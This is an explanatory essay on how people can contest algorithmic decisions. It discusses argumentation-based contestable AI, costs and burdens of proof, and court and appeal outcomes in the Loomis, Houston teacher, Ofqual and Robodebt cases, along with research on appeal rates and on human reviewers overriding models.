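Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, recommend building systems that can take in new reasons, using a branch of AI that represents a decision as a set of arguments, some of which attack or support others. A contestable system would need to explain itself, receive the person's grounds for objecting, and correct itself if the objection succeeded. They consider ordinary counterfactual explanations inadequate because a person gets one answer, cannot ask a further question and learns nothing about the reasoning.

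In one example, a lender has three rules. An applicant with a job and no career breaks has continuous employment, an applicant with continuous employment gets a loan, and anyone else is refused. A parent who took leave is therefore refused. The parent could object to the refusal, to the inference that the leave meant they lacked continuous employment, or to the rule that every applicant must have continuous employment. An explanation that listed only "career breaks" would not show how the lender interpreted them. If the parent's objection succeeded, the lender could add an exception for parental leave to the first rule, which would also help later applicants.

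A simple version for the tenant might begin with three arguments:

1. The lender argues for refusal because the estimated chance of repayment is 0.71.
2. The tenant attacks this argument with six years of rent payments as large as the loan instalments.
3. The lender attacks the tenant's argument, because the tenant will have to go on paying rent as well as the loan.

Under one common rule, an argument that nobody attacks stands and defeats whatever it attacks. The lender's reply therefore stands, the tenant's argument fails, and the refusal remains. But suppose the tenant shows that they also saved an amount equal to the instalment every month. That defeats the lender's reply, so the rent payments count again and the case for refusal fails. The result changes even though no input was wrong, and both sides can see which argument changed it.

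Real disputes are rarely so clear. Saving half the instalment each month would weaken the lender's reply without obviously defeating it, so the system would need a measure of each argument's strength. Algocate, an interactive tool by Henin and Le Métayer, generates evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues object that it requires a complete logical statement of the organisation's norms and a ranking of arguments by strength, which few organisations could provide. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) studies systems that give arguments numerical strengths, but someone still has to choose the numbers. Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet combined the parts into a complete system and that doing so will take considerable engineering.

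One design question listed in *Designing for Contestation* (2021) is whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision. In the tenant's case it would, unless the system could accept an argument about rent that its designers had not foreseen, but a human reviewer can at least read the receipts.

### Costs and burdens of proof

A lender may worry that people will use their queries to copy its model. Stewart replies that 50 queries reveal very little about a system with 10 to 50 inputs, because the inputs can interact in too many ways. This is plausible for a complex model but false for the loan formula. An applicant who knew the formula's general form could work out the rest with four queries, by submitting their real inputs and then changing each of the three in turn. For example, raising the income by 10,000 raises the estimated chance from 0.71 to 0.79. This corresponds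 to an increase of 0.4 in the score, which reveals the weight of 0.04.

The risk of disclosing a formula depends on what people could do with it. SCHUFA is already publishing the points in its new score, so evidently not every credit business needs secrecy. Gaming is a more serious concern if people can change an input without becoming more likely to repay, and Huang and Grote warn that privileged people are usually better able to do this. Stewart proposes that licensed representatives question fraud detection systems on people's behalf, because direct access would help criminals avoid detection. For jobs and housing, Stewart points out that testers in the United States have submitted matched applications since 1968 to detect housing discrimination, without the widespread gaming that some feared.

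An organisation could also game the procedure by programming its system to recognise common test changes and ignore them, while continuing to discriminate against real applicants. Stewart compares this to cheating on car emissions tests and suggests unannounced checks with unusual changes, and penalties for treating test queries differently.

Privacy limits the number of queries, because answers can reveal information about the people in the training data. Contesting a decision can also require people to give up some of their own privacy. Behm would have had to discuss his bipolar disorder to show that the personality test was unfair, and the tenant would have to hand over six years of payment records. This is easier to accept than a lender collecting the same information from everyone, since the person chooses what to reveal, but someone who badly needs a loan may not feel they have much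 choice.

How much staff time this would take is hard to estimate. Stewart expects the testing system to cost less than a tenth of what an organisation spends on deploying its model. For comparison, Stewart puts American credit disputes at about 8 million a year and $5 to $10 each. The 8 million figure looks low, since Equifax alone was processing about 765,000 disputes a month. The $5 to $10 figure is also a poor guide, because most of those disputes were an exchange of numeric codes, and reading a tenant's receipts and deciding what they show would take much longer. Case workers would add to the cost, but without them the remedies would mostly help people who already understand statistics. Stewart proposes publicly funded testing services and a standard set of tests that runs on request, but accepts that most people would probably need professional help.

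The remedies also divide the work of proof differently.

| Remedy | What the person has to show | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed inputs | That an entry is wrong | Show the inputs and correct the error |
| Reported multiplicity | Nothing | Train other models and report how many disagree |
| What-if access | The true inputs, if they differ from the file | Run the altered inputs |
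| Overruling evidence | That a new fact changes their chances enough | Consider the evidence |
| Interrogation rights | That an irrelevant change affects the score | Justify the difference |
| Argument systems | Grounds for attacking an argument | Answer the attack or revise the rule |

Overruling evidence fits the tenant's complaint best, but it also requires the most from the tenant. Only the lender has repayment records for thousands of borrowers, and it may never have compared them with rent payments. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the same thing, a loan for someone who will repay it. They leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict. It would be reasonable for the tenant to prove that the receipts are genuine and explain why they matter, and for the lender then to explain why they do not change its estimate.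 A lender with no data on rent could not honestly claim to know that rent is irrelevant, but it could say that it does not know how much the payments matter.

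## What happens when people challenge a score?

Most remedies that researchers propose are untested, but people have been challenging scores in courts and appeal systems for years. The results depend heavily on what the rules let people challenge. A court rejected the inference itself in only one of the four cases below.

| Case | What people could attack | What they could not attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
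| A defendant's risk score, Wisconsin | The answers fed into the tool | The tool's weights | The sentence stood |
| Teachers' ratings, Houston | The lack of any way to check the calculation | Whether the ratings measured good teaching | The district stopped dismissing teachers over ratings they could not test |
| Calculated exam grades, England | Wrong data and procedural errors | Teachers' judgements, or the model's result for one pupil | Pupils got the higher of two grades after a change of policy |
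| Welfare debts, Australia | Each debt, if the person had the records | In practice, the method, until a test case | A court rejected the method, and the government repaid the money |

### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the risk tool, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned these scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

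Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the scores because the developer, Northpointe, kept the tool's weights secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). His report listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have argued that other facts showed the scores were inaccurate. But he could not find out how much the 12 arrests had added to his scores, or which people the tool had compared him with.

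The court did limit how judges can use such scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports must also warn judges that the weights are secret, that nobody has yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. To illustrate the last problem, the state's corrections department said that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of breaking supervision rules will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offence.

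None of this helped Loomis, because the sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. Such a statement is hard to test. When a score is officially one factor among several, a person challenging it may have to show both that it was wrong and that it affected the decision.

The court also had a limited understanding of the tool. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The majority had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

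### Ratings that nobody could recalculate

Houston's school district rated teachers partly by their pupils' test results, using software from the company SAS. The software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A score below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. Two teachers with the same difference of −4 but standard errors of 1.9 and 2.1 would score −2.11 and −1.90, so only the first would get the lowest rating. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

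Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas distinguished two complaints that people often confuse: that teachers could not tell whether the program had calculated their scores correctly from the right data, and that even correct scores did not measure good teaching.

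The judge let the complaint about how scores were calculated go to trial. SAS treated its program as a trade secret, and the district admitted that it did not check the scores either. An expert for the teachers had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, and still could not reproduce the ratings. The district told teachers that correcting a known mistake in one person's data would mean paying to run the whole analysis again, which could change everyone else's scores. A teacher who wanted to verify one score would therefore have needed the data behind all of them. The judge held that SAS could keep its program secret, but that the district could not use that secrecy to justify dismissing people without a fair procedure.

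The teachers lost on whether the scores measured good teaching. They argued that the ratings were unstable, biased against teachers of certain classes and often at odds with other measures. But to pass the constitutional test, a policy need only be a rational way to pursue a legitimate goal, and the judge held that this allows governments to use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. So under the constitution, the teachers could challenge how their scores were calculated but had almost no way to challenge the inference from test results to effectiveness.

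The Houston school district had also argued that the rating was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The Wisconsin court accepted a similar argument about Loomis's scores, but the Houston judge did not believe the district's, given its policy of removing teachers with low ratings.

The case was settled in October 2017 without reaching trial. According to the teachers' union AFT in *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. It also paid $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, as Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. Under the settlement, it could presumably use such ratings again if a supplier published its formula and data, even if the ratings measured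 teaching poorly.

### Exam grades without exams

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Instead, teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), by the exam regulator Ofqual, explains how exam boards then set the final grades. The boards used a school's past results, adjusted for how well that year's pupils had done in earlier tests, to predict how many of each grade the school would get. They then gave out those grades in rank order. Suppose a school entered 40 pupils for a subject and the model predicted four A grades. The pupil ranked fifth would get a B at best, even if the teachers had submitted an A. For small groups, the boards relied more on the teachers' grades.

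Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The next day, Ofqual's *Extraordinary regulatory framework* (2020) set out the grounds of appeal. Only schools could appeal, on their pupils' behalf. The guidance distinguished sharply between wrong data and wrong conclusions.

| Objection | Ground for appeal? |
|---|---|
| The exam board did not follow its procedures | Yes |
| The school confused two pupils with similar names | Yes |
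| The exam board used another school's past results | Yes |
| The teachers should have ranked the pupil higher | No |
| The pupil did much better in a mock exam | No |
| The school's results had been improving every year | No |
| Earlier pupils were not comparable, for example because a girls' school had begun to admit boys | In exceptional cases |

The last ground came closest to challenging the inference, because it let a school argue that the model had used the wrong reference class. But the school needed objective evidence, normally statistics, that this year's pupils as a group differed from earlier ones. It would win only if the exam board could find another method more likely to give accurate results. A single outstanding pupil at a school with poor past results could not make this argument.

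Ofqual (2020) gave pupils a practical reason for not reopening the rankings. Moving one pupil up would push others down, and those pupils would then need a chance to appeal too. Houston had the same difficulty with its ratings. Pupils who thought their grade did not reflect their ability could sit the exam in the autumn. This gave them recourse but did not let them contest the original grade.

The rules on appeals mattered much less after 17 August, when Ofqual announced that pupils would get the higher of the calculated grade and the grade their school had submitted. The official record in *Appeals for GCSE, AS, A level and Project qualifications* confirms that they did. The exam board Pearson (2020) told pupils that a final grade below the one their school had submitted would now be an error, and that the school should appeal. The change of policy gave pupils a remedy they could not have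 won by appealing. International Baccalaureate students also got such a remedy through a policy change that month.

### Average income treated as proof of debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a much simpler inference. People on unemployment and similar benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. From 2015 the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or bank statements, a program spread the annual income evenly over the year and treated the average as what the person had earned each fortnight.

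Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job, and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Their average income over the year's 26 fortnights is A$1,000. Although the annual income and the person's reports were both correct, the program would wrongly infer that the person had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and owed the government money.

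Past income is verifiable, so people could in principle disprove the debt, but they had to find payslips from years earlier, while the government's only evidence was the average. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled for some people, holding that an average did not prove a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the government had neither appealed these rulings nor changed its method to follow them.

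The government abandoned the method only after Deanna Amato brought a test case. In November 2019, the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that averaged income had not been enough to establish her debt. When the same court approved the settlement of a class action in June 2021, it put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them and had to repay it. For more than two years, people who appealed to the tribunal could have their debts cancelled, while the program kept producing the same kind of debt for everyone else.

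### What 168 cases can show

These four disputes are well known, so they may not be typical. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 and recorded whether the people affected had obtained evidence about the system, such as its inputs, outputs or logic. A case counted as a success if it led to a judgment or formal finding against the organisation, a court order, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

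| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 93% | 31 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% | 17 |

In the one success without access, mass lockouts from unemployment benefits in California were reversed after public and political pressure. Six of the eight failures with access were suits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to an American law that shields platforms from liability. Explanations seemed to make no difference. Among people with evidence, the success rate was 94 per cent both for those who had received a detailed explanation and for those who had received none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

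As Stewart accepts, the gap between 93 and 9 per cent does not show that access to evidence causes success. Suppose 100 people have strong cases, which win 95 per cent of the time, 100 have weak cases, which win 5 per cent of the time, and access to evidence changes none of the results. If 90 people with strong cases obtain evidence but only 10 with weak cases do, 86 of the 100 cases with access will succeed, compared with 14 of the 100 without it. People with strong cases might well get more evidence, because judges are more willing to order disclosure in those cases and lawyers are more willing to take them on. People who cannot get evidence may also never sue, in which case they would not appear in the survey.

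Stewart's sampling method adds to the problem. For regulators' actions, Stewart looked for consent decrees, large settlements and formal findings, nearly all of which count as successes by definition. Many entries are therefore enforcement actions or audits, and some have little to do with contesting a score, such as a case about a food delivery company's hidden fees. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the people affected could make a specific, testable claim and no access if they could not. People with a specific claim are more likely to win for reasons other than access.

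Stewart did all the coding alone. Recoding 50 cases two weeks later produced the same judgement about access in 47 of them, but this tests consistency, not accuracy. Stewart codes Loomis as having had no access, although he had his scores and 21 of the inputs, and Stewart's definition of partial access includes individual risk scores. Stewart also writes that the Wisconsin court called the tool's opacity "a significant problem", but that phrase comes from Justice Abrahamson's separate opinion, which was about the court's lack of understanding. Stewart discusses claims against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as failures despite access, but the case list codes all three as having no access. The list also contains 13 failures without access instead of 10, and it leaves out the Houston teachers.

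Correcting these mistakes would not remove the pattern, since one success in 14 is still very few. The survey is reasonable evidence that people who reach court without evidence usually lose. To find out whether evidence would help people who now lack it, researchers would need something closer to an experiment, such as giving a random half of rejected applicants access to the model and comparing how many decisions the organisation reversed in each half.

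### How often people appeal and how often they win

Most people who object to a decision use the organisation's own procedure or none at all, and few go to court. *Designing for Contestation* describes a survey of 519 social media users by Sarah Myers West, in which 230 people had appealed after a platform removed their content and 245 had not. Some who had not appealed said they did not know how or did not expect an answer. Those who had appealed complained that instructions were missing, that they got no reply and that they could not reach a human being. People who answer such a survey probably care more about removals than most users do, so the true share who appeal may be lower.

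Better figures are available for health insurance in the United States. Many older Americans get their public Medicare coverage through private insurers, which must approve some treatments in advance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in January 2025 that these insurers had fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 81.7 per cent of the refusals that were appealed.

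The reversal rate of about 80 per cent applies only to refusals that were appealed. On these figures, insurers received about 374,000 appeals and reversed about 306,000 refusals, which is just under 10 per cent of all refusals. Nobody reviewed the 88 per cent that were not appealed. If every reversal corrected an error and every failed appeal was groundless, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if none of the unreviewed refusals were wrong, to 98 per cent, if all of them were. Doctors probably appeal when they expect to win, which suggests that the true share is below 80 per cent. But patients who are very ill or have nobody to help them may not appeal even when they have a good case.

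A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was unreasonable, either. The doctor may have sent records with the appeal that the insurer had not seen, as the tenant with the rent receipts might do. But a high reversal rate does show that insurers often change their own decisions when they review them. That is a good reason to examine the refusals that nobody appealed, for instance by reviewing a random sample.

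These figures cover all refusals, whatever part a model played in them. *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a lawsuit filed in November 2023, concerns one model, nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families who sued allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for nursing care too early, that more than 90 per cent of the refusals patients appeal are reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. No court has ruled on these percentages. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge allowed the breach of contract claims to continue.

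A forecast of recovery time is easier to contest than a credit score, because the patient can disprove it in weeks rather than years. If the model predicts 17 days of care and the patient still cannot stand on day 18, a doctor can confirm that the forecast was wrong. A refused borrower cannot produce such evidence, because they never get the loan. But the patient has to appeal while ill, and may have to pay for the care or go home before the insurer answers.

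### Who manages to appeal

Appealing is harder for some people than for others. In Stewart's survey, 9 of the 32 finished cases brought by private lawyers or by people acting alone lacked access to evidence, while none of the 34 brought by government agencies did. The Houston teachers had a union of more than 6,000 members to pay for experts, and the English pupils depended on their schools to appeal for them.

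Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied how people follow up and contest decisions about land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. People often could not use their rights without long-term help from charity workers or lawyers. The researchers conclude that organisations should do more to prevent wrong refusals and make contesting easier, instead of leaving the work to the people they refuse. Because the study was qualitative, it can show how people get stuck but can't estimate how common this is.

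Yurrita Semperena (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, based on interviews about a system that identifies illegal holiday rentals. Participants' ability to contest its decisions depended on their dealings with officials and support from other people, as well as the information they received. An appeal system that consists of a web form and an explanation would leave out much of that contact and support.

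### What people think is a fair appeal

Researchers have mostly tested whether people find an appeal fair, not whether it corrects mistakes. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between imaginary review processes that differed in who did the review, whether the person could take part, and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest. Their reasons included that it offered the best chance of a favourable result and that the reviewer could understand their situation.

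In an experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, first published in 2023 and included in Yurrita Semperena's dissertation, 267 people judged a loan decision that came with or without an explanation, human oversight and a way to appeal. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect, which seems to conflict with the preference that Lyons and colleagues found, possibly because the two studies asked about different things. Someone who oversees a system doesn't have to hear from the applicant, but someone who reviews an appeal has to consider the applicant's case. A later study in the dissertation found that human involvement made decisions seem fairer, and that it mattered who the decision makers were, what type of model they used and where the data came from.

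If the option to appeal makes a refusal seem fairer, it may also make people more willing to accept a wrong one, and a lender could take advantage of that. None of the experiments measured whether the appeals would have led to better decisions.

### Whether reviewers correct the model

What happens when people challenge a score depends on who hears the appeal. In Wisconsin, the corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not consider, and Northpointe encouraged them in its guide to override the score when appropriate. In Houston, teachers alleged that supervisors had to bring their ratings of classroom teaching into line with the computer's scores. The district denied having this policy, and the judge found that the evidence left the matter in dispute. If the allegation was right, a supervisor who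 saw a low-scoring teacher give excellent lessons would have been under pressure to rate the lessons lower.

Studies of people who work with scores find both useful corrections and harmful ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where call workers saw scores for the risk to a child. For a time, a software fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could also read the details of each call, which gave them a way to notice errors.

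*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of American bail decisions, found that 90 per cent of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm did not have, and to react less to striking events.

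People without such facts have little basis for judging a score. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked members of the public to make predictions about defendants and loan applicants with a model's help. The participants were poor at judging the accuracy of the model and of their own predictions, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. They were not professionals, but a loan officer who reviews a refusal using the same three inputs and score is in a similar position.

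None of these studies examined appeals, where the reviewer also hears from the person. But they suggest that reviewers are most likely to improve on a model when they have relevant information that the model lacks. The tenant's rent receipts would give a loan officer such information, if the right to a review let the tenant submit them.
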